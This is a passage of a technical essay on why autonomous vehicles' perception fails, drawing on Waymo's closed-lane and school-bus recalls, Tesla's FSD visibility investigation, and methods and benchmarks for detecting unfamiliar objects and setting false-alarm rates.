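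Waymo writes that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. These construction zones were planned in advance, so the cars need not have relied on perception alone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. It writes that its cars in the Bay Area wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first error is a failure to respond, and the second is a failure to understand. The "and/or" leaves open whether the cars made one of these errors or both, and whether all seven made the same one.

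The June software remedy addressed both possibilities. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, took further steps to keep cars away from planned closures, and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, had described these repairs only in general terms.

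The problem came back in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April to 18 May | 13 entries into closed construction zones |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs the software remedy, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
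| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn counts and the size of the new recall. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the 6 November update and reports that cones marked the lanes the three cars entered on 9 November. Waymo says it resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July. Waymo may have returned to freeways in stages.

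California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, based its restriction on two events described in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. These entries may be among the eight in the recall, so adding them to that total could count them twice. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents.

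Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets as well. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". On 19 November Waymo filed the new recall with another about police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem and again said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane events.

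The absence of collisions is some evidence of safety. The cars may well have continued to detect and avoid the workers and machines around them, even if their software had not registered that the lane was closed. But 11 entries are too few to show that such entries are nearly harmless. If each entry independently had a 24% chance of a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). A construction zone also puts workers where drivers do not expect people on foot, and the workers rely on the cones to keep traffic out.

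### School buses, 2025 and 2026

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

The cars had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. These features had caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would then drive on to clear the way. Most cars received the release in mid-September. On 22 September,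 a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and continued before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo later identified this as the first known case.

These cars had seen the bus and had begun to react correctly to its signals. The error was in understanding, because the software misjudged what the vehicles around it were trying to do. The repair, however, changed the response, so that the system no longer gave clearing the way priority over staying still for a school bus. This was sensible because a car that always waits for the stop arm is safe even when it misjudges the bus driver's intentions, so engineers did not have to perfect the predictions first. The part of the system that a company repairs is therefore not always the part where the fault began.

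Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and decided on the recall in December. It had linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour. The last was from 14 November, when some cars may not yet have had the new software. Waymo knew of no collisions, and said the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. Claims Journal reports that the query covers nearly 3,000 vehicles and follows numerous incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

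A majority of violations after the repair does not prove that it failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while roughly nine months of school followed the repair. Suppose the cars committed r violations a month before the repair, and the repair cut that rate by two thirds. The expected numbers would then be 2r before and 9 × r/3 = 3r after, so 60% of the violations would still come after the repair. Growth in the number of cars or trips would raise that share further. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, both before and after.

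It also needs to know how the later violations happened. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of such events, which suggests that its cars had sometimes passed stopped buses before the increase. The software update was meant to fix one mechanism, in which a car stops and then moves off to clear the way. A car that never recognised the stop arm, perhaps because a lorry hid it, would pass the bus for a different reason, and the update might not prevent that.

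### Why the causes are hard to separate from outside

A bystander who films a car driving between cones records its path and speed. At least three different faults could produce the same film.

| Fault | What the car's records would contain | Repair that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the cones | Few or no cones in the list of objects | More training examples, or a lower threshold |
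| The software lists the cones but treats the lane as open | Cones in the list, and a lane marked open | Better rules or training for inferring that a lane is closed |
| The planner enters a lane marked closed to avoid something else | A lane marked closed, and a plan that enters it | A different order of priorities |

Passengers cannot tell perception failures from planning failures either. One passenger, whose car entered a Bay Area construction zone in May, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". This suggests that the car behaved erratically, which could have come from a detector losing track of the cones or a planner repeatedly switching between two bad options.

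The NTSB could separate the causes in Tempe because it obtained the outputs of Uber's system for the last seconds before the crash, along with an explanation of how the software used them. It published its findings about 20 months after the crash. Most incidents never get such a detailed investigation. A recall report is a form, a few pages long, in which the manufacturer describes its own product. It has to identify the defect and the remedy but doesn't have to include the recordings. In all three of Waymo's reports, the space for the cause is blank, although the reports on the freeways and the school buses give some explanation elsewhere. Waymo has the best evidence about what happened and a commercial interest in how regulators and passengers interpret it.

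The remedies don't show how much perception contributed either, because companies usually change several things at once. If the entries into closed lanes had stopped after June, nobody outside Waymo could have known whether the reason was better recognition, different priorities, lower speeds or better information about planned closures. Engineers could test each change separately by replaying the 13 recorded approaches with only that change in place, but a company whose cars are entering construction zones has good reason to install every plausible improvement together.

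Even full records may not always show whether a vehicle failed to see an object or failed to respond to it. In Uber's 2018 system, separate programs detected, tracked, predicted and planned, and each left an output that investigators could inspect. In more recent designs, the parts exchange embeddings and are trained together. The planner may then react to traces of a cone that is missing from the list of detected objects, or ignore a cone that is on the list. Investigators can still change the input, for example by removing the cones from a recording, and check whether the planned path changes. But "failed to see" and "failed to respond" describe a system with separate steps, and they fit a jointly trained one only roughly.

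The part perception played is fairly clear in three of the four cases. The sensors and detectors picked up the woman in Tempe, the flood water and the school buses, and the failures came later, in the tracking, the predictions or the choice of manoeuvre. The freeway entries are the only case in which a plain failure to recognise something may have been the main cause, and Waymo's account confirms this only for the signs in Phoenix. These few cases became public because of a death, citations, videos or a company's own monitoring, so they cannot show how common each type of failure is. They do suggest that a better detector alone would not have prevented most of these incidents.

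This is a partial objection to the concern about learned perception. Engineers could have written down in advance that people cross roads away from crossings, or that a car should stay still for a school bus, without solving the problem of defining a pedestrian. Defining a closed lane is more like that problem. Workers can close a lane with cones, barrels, signs, flares or a parked lorry with a flashing arrow, and police can close a whole freeway by weaving slowly across it. Human drivers recognise all of these as closures, though nobody has listed every form a closure can take. Cones can also stand beside an open lane, so a rule against driving between cones would sometimes stop a car that should continue, which is dangerous on a freeway.

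### What a recurrence after a repair can show

When one person makes a driving mistake, other drivers rarely learn from it, but Waymo could correct its school-bus software in about 3,000 cars within two weeks. If each incident led to a lasting repair, a fleet would steadily become safer as it encountered more of the long tail of rare situations.

Repeated incidents of the same general kind put that hope in doubt, but the number of entries alone is hard to interpret. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* reports that Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. At that rate, it would have provided about 2.9 million trips between 1 October and 9 November. If one trip in ten used a freeway, the 11 entries would amount to one in roughly 26,000 freeway trips. Comparing this with the spring would require knowing how many freeway trips the cars made then and how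 many closures they met, and neither figure is public. "Largely isolated" may fairly describe how rare the entries were, but it is less convincing as a claim that they were unrelated.

The 13 entries in the spring happened on only three days, seven of them on 18 May. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if it can't handle the layout of a particular closure, each car that arrives may drive in. Human drivers would probably respond to a confusing layout in more varied ways, and the later ones could see what happened to the first. The number of entries depends partly on how many Waymo cars used that road before somebody intervened, so the number of different closures that the software failed to handle would be a better guide to how widespread the weakness is.

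A recurrence also doesn't prove that the earlier repair was useless or that the old fault has returned. The June update may have prevented many other entries. The autumn entries may involve closures with features absent in the spring, and the new recall includes cars with Waymo's sixth-generation system, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

The autumn entries show that the evidence available in June did not justify treating the problem as solved. Waymo had identified the hazard, changed the software and returned to the freeways, and any tests it ran in between did not reveal that its cars would still enter closed lanes several times within six weeks. After the update of 6 November, there were three more entries in three days. With the school buses, Waymo writes that it validated the update successfully before installing it. If NHTSA finds that the same behaviour continued, that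 validation missed something important. If it finds other causes, the validation may have been sound, but it tested something narrower than whether Waymo's cars would stop passing school buses.

Each reported case, like an example in a training set, specifies the right behaviour for only one scene. Engineers can check that the repaired software behaves correctly in that scene and in similar simulated ones. How much it improves elsewhere depends on which other scenes it processes in a similar way, and people may misjudge this. A person sees a ramp closed by a sign and a lane closed by cones as two examples of the same thing, but a network may process them very differently. An engineer who adds "closed lane" to a list of known hazards may therefore have covered much less of the problem than the phrase suggests.

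Some safeguards depend on the same perception whose failures they are supposed to cover. The June software made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, so a car that failed to recognise the zone would not slow down. The safeguard still helps if the zone is easier to recognise from inside, where there are machines and workers, than from the approach. A check that did not depend on the car's perception, such as a reliable feed of planned closures from the road authority, would fail on different occasions. It would miss emergency closures and crews who start early, but a car that used both perception and the feed would miss a zone only when both failed at once.

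Repairs can also create new failures. The school-bus problem began with a change to the prediction software, presumably intended as an improvement, which interacted badly with a courtesy feature already in the cars. Testing the new predictions against what other road users actually did would not necessarily have exposed this, because average accuracy could rise while errors around stopped buses became more frequent. Engineers can guard against old faults by running every new version through all the recorded incidents, but those could not have included the first school-bus case before it happened.

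For these reasons, a long list of repaired incidents is weak evidence about closures that no car has encountered. California's DMV requires more than such a list before it will lift the restriction. Waymo must show that its cars notice construction zones and emergency vehicles, react to them safely, and can handle "other roadway situations" within their ODD, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*. The condition sets no number of test closures, and "other roadway situations" raises the question that Marko and colleagues asked about lists of objects, which is when such a list is sufficiently complete.

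## Whether a system can tell that it does not understand a scene

Nobody can list every form a closed lane can take, but a car could still handle an unlisted form safely if its software flagged the scene as unfamiliar and slowed the car down. Engineers therefore add monitors, programs that run alongside a detector and estimate how reliable its output is. Methods that try to flag inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution detection. To be useful, a monitor has to warn in the right scenes and rarely in others, and the car needs a safe way to respond.

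### Noise and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. A person standing 150 metres away at dusk may cover only a few pixels, and the picture might equally show a post. Another million training pictures of distant figures would not help the system tell which it is, because the information never reached the camera. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If someone rides past in full daylight on a vehicle that appears nowhere in the training data, the picture is clear, but training did not determine the right output.

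The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. A better sensor or a closer look reduces noise, so a car that slows down may soon have a clear picture of the distant figure. The strange vehicle will be just as unfamiliar at ten metres, and only new training examples would help. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) mentions a third kind, distributional uncertainty, which was proposed because the usual estimates of the other two may mean little for inputs unlike the training data.

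Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, treat perception as a form of measurement. Engineers who measure a length never know its true value, so they report an uncertainty with the result and list everything that might contribute to that uncertainty. Czarnecki and Salay want developers to do the same for a perception result such as "pedestrian ahead, standing still".

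They draw perception as a triangle whose corners are a concept such as "pedestrian", the real situation, and the sensor data. Sensors turn the situation into data, and an algorithm uses the data to describe the situation in terms of the concept. Machine learning needs one triangle for development, when people label recorded data and train a model on it, and another for operation, when the model interprets new, unlabelled data. Uncertainty can enter at seven points, shown here with illustrative examples.

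| Source of uncertainty | Example: a person carrying a mattress | How engineers can assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Is the mattress part of the pedestrian? | Expert review, disagreement among annotators |
| Coverage in development | No training scene shows anyone carrying furniture | Statistics on the scenes collected, and field tests to find the unforeseen ones |
| Situation | The mattress hides everything but the legs | Measures of distance, lighting and how much is hidden |
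| Sensor | At night the legs are a dark blur | Studies of how results change with the sensor |
| Labels | One annotator's box includes the mattress, another's does not | Established measures of agreement |
| Model | Training may have produced a detector that relies on heads | Confidence measures, including those described below |
| Operation | People move house more often here than in the training data | Novelty detection |

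The situation and sensor factors mostly contribute noise, while the model and operation factors mostly involve missing knowledge. Czarnecki and Salay recommend assessing these four factors both during development and while the car drives. Their position paper gives no method for combining all seven factors into one figure.

### A confident label for an unknown object

The simplest monitor would use the detector's confidence. The table gives invented scores for a detector with four classes, in the order pedestrian, cyclist, car and background.

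| In front of the camera | Scores | Highest softmax percentage | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in plain view | 12, 4, 2, 3 | Over 99.9% pedestrian | −12.0 |
| Person half hidden by a van | 5, 3, 1, 4.5 | 57% pedestrian | −5.6 |
| Loose horse, seen from the front | 5, 0, −1, 1 | 97% pedestrian | −5.0 |
| Mannequin on the pavement | 11.5, 3, 2, 3 | Over 99.9% pedestrian | −11.5 |

The horse scores only 5 for "pedestrian", far below the 12 scored by the person in plain view. But softmax uses only the differences between scores, and the horse scores even lower for the other three classes, so softmax gives "pedestrian" 97%. Blum and colleagues show a real case in which a leading network of the time labelled a tiger "person" with high confidence.

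Checking the scores against results doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a test contains 10,000 candidates that score about 0.97, and 9,700 of the labels are right. The scores are then well calibrated, even if 20 of the candidates are animals and all 20 are labelled wrongly. A score of 0.97 describes how often such labels are right across the test data, so it doesn't show that a particular object is familiar or that its label is correct.

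### Four ways to measure unfamiliarity

Maximum softmax probability turns the detector's confidence into an alarm score:

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

p_k is the softmax percentage for class k, written as a fraction. The half-hidden person scores 0.43 and the horse 0.03, so any threshold low enough to flag the horse also flags the person. The method responds to ambiguity from any cause, and the horse is not ambiguous to this detector.

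The score can still serve as a first filter. Mu, Chen and Xu (*LARAD*, 2026) calculate it across the picture and use another part of their network to examine patches that score above 0.1. They train that part partly on pictures where they have moved ordinary street objects, such as bins, into the road, so it learns to look for misplaced objects as well as strange textures. A patch that the main network labels with 97% confidence would score below 0.1, so it would not get this second check.

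The energy score uses the overall level of the class scores z_k:

E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Higher energy indicates a less familiar object. If every class score falls by 10, the softmax percentages stay the same but the energy rises by 10. With a threshold of −8, the monitor flags the horse and passes the person in plain view, but it also flags the half-hidden person and misses the mannequin, whose scores look like a real person's. Another weakness is that the usual training loss depends on the softmax percentages, and so only on the gaps between scores. That loss does not require unfamiliar objects to receive low scores overall, although they often do.

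Distance in feature space looks at an earlier stage of the calculation. Before a network produces class scores, it turns the picture into a long list of numbers, its features f(x). Engineers record the features of the training examples and calculate the average μ_k for each class and a matrix V that describes how the features vary around it. The distance to the nearest class is

d(x) = min_k √[(f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)]

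If the features vary independently, this formula measures differences in standard deviations. Suppose pedestrians average 4.0 on one feature and 1.0 on another, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2. A horse at 4.5 and 2.0 is one standard deviation away on the first feature and five on the second, so its distance is √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. If the pedestrians' features follow a bell curve, about 99% of pedestrians lie within a distance of 3, so the horse stands out unless it is closer to some other class.

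*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the averages with a learned estimate of how densely the training examples fill each part of feature space, and flags regions of a picture where the density is low. Another program outlines the objects so that the scores can be averaged over each one. The results depend heavily on the choice of features. With one type of network, average precision (AP) on three sets of road pictures was 51.9 when the features came from training on labelled photographs, and 68.7 when they came from a network trained on unlabelled images. A distance can reveal only the differences that the features record. If a network has learned to ignore the difference between fur and a coat, its features for a horse may be close to those for pedestrians.

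The fourth method compares several networks. Engineers train T copies, or run one network T times with different parts randomly switched off, and average the resulting percentages p_t to get p̄. Two quantities then help to separate noise from missing knowledge:

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c ln p̄_c

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

The entropy H is zero when one class has 100% and grows as the percentages spread out over the classes c. The term I measures how much of this spread comes from disagreement between the copies. Suppose two copies classify a picture as "pedestrian" or "post". If both give 50% to each class, H is 0.69 and I is zero, because their outputs are the same, which suggests that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives 99% to "pedestrian" and the other gives 99% to "post", the average is still 50% for each class and H is still 0.69, but I rises to 0.64. The copies have learned to classify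 this picture differently, which points to missing knowledge.

However, copies trained on the same data can share a mistake. If every copy has learned to associate guitars with people, for example, I stays near zero when they all wrongly report a person beside a guitar. In the ResNet-50 experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, an alarm that sounded whenever two copies disagreed would have flagged only about half of the unusual photographs, and also about a quarter of the ordinary ones.

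Czarnecki and Salay mention another approach, in which a network learns to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, that image is probably unlike the ones it was trained on. Each method produces a number, and an engineer has to choose the threshold for an alarm.

### How well the methods do on strange objects

Blum and colleagues introduced the Fishyscapes benchmark in 2019 to test methods for detecting unfamiliar objects in street scenes. In one part they pasted objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes into pictures from the German data set Cityscapes. Another part uses real photographs of objects left on roads. None of the methods they tried was accurate enough for safety-critical use.

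Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) built *SegmentMeIfYouCan* to offer more variety and use only real pictures. Its anomaly track has 100 pictures with 26 types of strange object anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 pictures with 31 types of object on the road, and tests only whether a method can tell if the surface is drivable. The team keeps the correct answers private so that nobody can tune a method to them.

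Both benchmarks score individual pixels. The usual false-alarm figure is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags as anomalous when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. These results are among the best published in 2025 and 2026.

| Test | Method | AP | Ordinary pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies anywhere | *LARAD* | 96.6 | 2.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles on the road | *SAFe* | 95.5 | 0.04% |
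| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | *SAFe* | 99.6 | 0.004% |
| Fishyscapes, real objects | PixOOD | 93.6 | 0.5% |

The last row comes from Mu and colleagues' comparison. Delić and colleagues list only 40.6 and 8.9% for PixOOD on the real Fishyscapes objects, perhaps because they cite a 2024 version of the method and Mu and colleagues cite a 2026 one. Delić and colleagues' own methods flagged 11.0% and 11.6% of ordinary pixels in those photographs, so a method can lead on one test and do rather badly on another.

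Changing the surroundings can cause more false alarms. UNO, a method from 2024, flagged 2.0% of ordinary pixels on the anomaly track, fewer than *LARAD*. On still images from ISSU, a larger benchmark that Delić and colleagues also used, it flagged 92.9% after training on Cityscapes, but only 3.0% after training on ISSU's own scenes. *SAFe*'s rate rose much less, from 4.1% on the anomaly track to 16.9% on ISSU, in both cases after training on Cityscapes. So distribution shift affects the monitor too, and in a new place it may rate ordinary streets as just as anomalous as the objects it is supposed to find.

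Some features of the tests make the methods look better than they are. *LARAD* wrongly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains in two examples that Mu and colleagues show. Chan and colleagues leave background mountains out of the scoring, so a false alarm there would not lower a method's score on their benchmark. They also set aside 85 pictures taken at night or in extreme weather, because these differ so much from the rest. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for lacking varied weather and complex scenes, and offers a new one.

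Speed is another limit. *SAFe* needs 7.7 seconds for one picture on a professional graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in that time. *LARAD* processes nearly 14 pictures a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, which is fast enough, but it has not yet been adapted to the smaller computers intended for vehicles.

### From pixels to alarms per hour

Anomalies are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses a lidar test with 193.9 million points, of which 87,499, or about one in 2,200, belong to anomalous objects. A monitor that caught 95% of the anomalous points and flagged 1% of the others would produce 23 false alarms for every correct detection.

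Engineers can't work out from a pixel rate how often the car will receive a false alarm, either. In a picture of 2 million pixels that is 39% road, 0.04% of the road pixels comes to about 300. The software can ignore them if they are scattered along the edges of shadows, but the car may brake if they form one patch. Every picture in the anomaly track contains at least one strange object, so results from the track don't cover what happens during hours of driving in which nothing strange appears.

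For a car, the useful unit is the frame. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames, and the system processes ten frames a second:

10 frames per second × 0.01 = 0.1 false alarms per second

That is one every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. If the car braked each time, it would be unusable and would endanger the drivers behind it.

One false alarm per thousand hours is a more tolerable target. A thousand hours contain 1,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 36 million frames, so the monitor may wrongly flag only one frame in 36 million:

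p = 1 / 36,000,000 ≈ 0.000003%

Even with a false-alarm rate 360,000 times lower than 1%, a fleet of 4,000 driverless cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have 40 false alarms a day.

Engineers can try to reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames in a row, but errors in successive frames are usually not independent, which makes this less effective. If they were independent, four in a row would have a probability of 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, which is about one false alarm in 2,800 hours. But a strange reflection that stays in view for two seconds causes 20 flagged frames in a row. If all 360 false frames an hour came in runs of 20, they would form 18 alarms, and requiring four in a row would remove none of them. Waiting for the extra three frames would also delay each alarm by 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres.

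The share of alarms that are real depends on how often real problems occur. Suppose a car meets a dangerous unfamiliar object once every 100 hours, and the monitor catches 95% of them. In a thousand hours, it gives an average of 9.5 useful alarms. At the stricter false-alarm rate, it also gives one false alarm, so the car can react firmly every time. If it wrongly flags 1% of frames, it gives 360,000 false alarms, or 18,000 if the flagged frames come in runs of 20 and each run counts as one alarm. The only practical response is then to ignore most alarms.

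Engineers can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the monitor's threshold, but then it misses more real problems. Concern about false alarms led to a one-second delay before emergency braking in Uber's 2018 system. The same concern applies to the warnings a driver assistance system gives the driver.

### Tesla's monitor for impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system rather than an ADS, because a human driver must supervise it throughout. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, meant to recognise when conditions such as glare or fog impair the cameras and to warn the driver.

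NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which Tesla's FSD was engaged and sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023, and another crash reportedly injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that about 2.4 million vehicles had the system. Tesla filed its report on the fatal crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day.

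By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency believes gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused under-reporting.

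On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It planned to examine six more incidents and to find out when Tesla had released the updated monitor and which cars had it.

A late alert is of little use. Suppose a car travels at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle hidden in dust. If the driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 40 metres before braking and another 33 before it stops. The alert must therefore come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle, and earlier if the driver has been relying on the system and looking elsewhere.

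In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked how often each of two versions of the monitor was right, gave false alarms and missed an impaired camera. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, how long it takes to warn the driver, and what Tesla gave up in return for less false braking. According to the letter, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had studied the effect on drivers.

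Tesla says the driver remains responsible. A footnote on its website states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Tesla told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera signals, eliminates the loss of performance from glare. Tesla's own analysis found that the updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes, so it probably would not have changed the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to the Reuters report published by KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

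Other statements by the company give drivers a different impression. NHTSA's letter quotes a Tesla post saying FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying it "can operate in all conditions". The agency thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that visibility was too poor for the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. By early December 2026, no recall or end to the investigation had become public.

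The nine crashes are evidence that the monitor can miss conditions as ordinary as low sun. A monitor that relies on the impaired cameras has to estimate from a poor picture how much the picture leaves out, and an empty road in fog can look much like a road with a stopped lorry hidden in it. The crashes are a biased sample of the monitor's performance, because a timely warning usually leaves no crash to investigate. They also do not show that FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, who also sees badly in it. That comparison needs the distance driven in poor visibility with and without the system. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not broken down by visibility.

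### What a driverless car can do after a warning

A driver assistance system can hand control to the human if it does so early enough, but a driverless car has nobody to take over. Under SAE's definitions, a Level 4 or 5 system must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that in two fatal crashes in the United States, Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether any warning made the cars stop. A driverless car that stops in a fast lane because it cannot see in fog creates the same obstacle, and other drivers probably cannot see well either.

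A less drastic response is to slow down until the car can stop within the distance at which it can still detect obstacles. With the delays and margins assumed earlier for a person in the car's path, a detection range of 20 metres allows about 34 km/h on a dry road, and a range of 60 metres allows about 75 km/h. Either speed may be acceptable on a city street. On a motorway, a car doing 34 km/h is nearly as dangerous to the traffic behind as a stationary one, so it should leave at the next exit or stop on a hard shoulder while its perception is still good enough to get it there.

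If vision fails suddenly, the car has to rely on its map, the last known positions of other vehicles and any sensors that still work while it stops. From 100 km/h, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about nine seconds and 129 metres. During that time, the car cannot check whether someone is standing on the hard shoulder it is steering towards. But if low sun blinds the camera for only two seconds, the car has slowed to about 78 km/h by the time the picture returns, and can carry on. Early, gentle braking therefore makes false alarms less disruptive, so engineers can set a lower threshold for it than for an emergency stop.

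An unfamiliar object in clear air is easier to deal with. The car can slow down, leave a wide gap, and assume that the horse may move in any direction, all without identifying it as a horse. If the car has already stopped and cannot find a safe way forward, it can ask a remote operator, who will usually recognise a horse at once. The operator is much less help when the camera is blinded, since the picture they receive is just as bad, or when the car has to decide within a second.

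Operators can also act before any warning by keeping cars off fast roads when fog is forecast, as Waymo did for floods. This matters more for a fleet than for a single car because fog may reach hundreds of cars within minutes. If they all stop where they are, they can block ambulances and each other.

All these responses depend on the monitor giving a warning. If the detector is confidently wrong and the monitor gives no warning, the car continues at full speed. One way to reduce this dependence is to check whether the road surface is clear, as Chan and colleagues do in their obstacle track, and let the car proceed only where there is positive evidence that it is. The person behind the mattress then counts as an obstacle whether or not any network flags them as unfamiliar. A cloud of steam or a drifting plastic bag also counts as an obstacle, so the car will sometimes brake for those too.

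## Whether more sensors, more data and larger models remove the problem

Lidar and radar can detect an obstacle without identifying it, so they can help a car drive only where the road is clear. Developers also collect more training data and build larger models so that fewer scenes are unfamiliar. These remedies lower the error rate, but none provides a specification of the correct output for every scene.

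### Space that is filled, whatever fills it

Occupancy detection divides the space around a car into small cubes and marks each one as filled or empty. In the test used by *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the space extends 40 metres ahead, behind and to each side, is 6.4 metres high, and is divided into 640,000 cubes (200 × 200 × 16) with 40-centimetre sides. The person carrying a mattress fills several cubes, which the car avoids.

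Many versions also assign each filled cube a class, and this test used a list of 17. *LOC* (2025) points out that no such list is complete, but a network that assigns the wrong class can still correctly mark the cube as filled.

Occupancy detection depends more on training with cameras than with lidar. Lidar measures distance directly, so conventional software can detect an object from several reflections above the road surface. With cameras alone, a network must estimate the distance to each surface from the image. It learns to do this from examples, so an unfamiliar object may be missing from the occupancy grid as well. *OCCUQ* (2025) adds an uncertainty estimate to camera-based occupancy detection and shows a construction site where the estimated uncertainty rose around rare road signs.

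Lidar has gaps too. If its beams are 1.3 degrees apart, the gap between them is 23 centimetres at 10 metres, so about seven beams hit a person 1.7 metres tall. At 40 metres the gap is 91 centimetres, so only one or two hit the person, and a box 30 centimetres high may lie between two beams. The 40-metre grid is also too short for some of the earlier braking examples, since a car at 50 km/h on a wet road needs a detection range of 49 metres.

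Engineers can state the requirement "do not drive into filled space" in physical terms, which makes it a useful partial specification. It would have applied to the woman in Tempe whatever label the software gave her. But an occupancy grid would not have kept Waymo's cars out of a closed lane or deep water, because the space between the lane's cones is empty and deep water has the same flat surface as a puddle.

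### When two detectors miss the same object

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss one object in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both miss the same object with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. In general, for two detectors with the same miss rate p,

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss the same objects.

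| Correlation ρ | Objects that both miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.6 | 600 |

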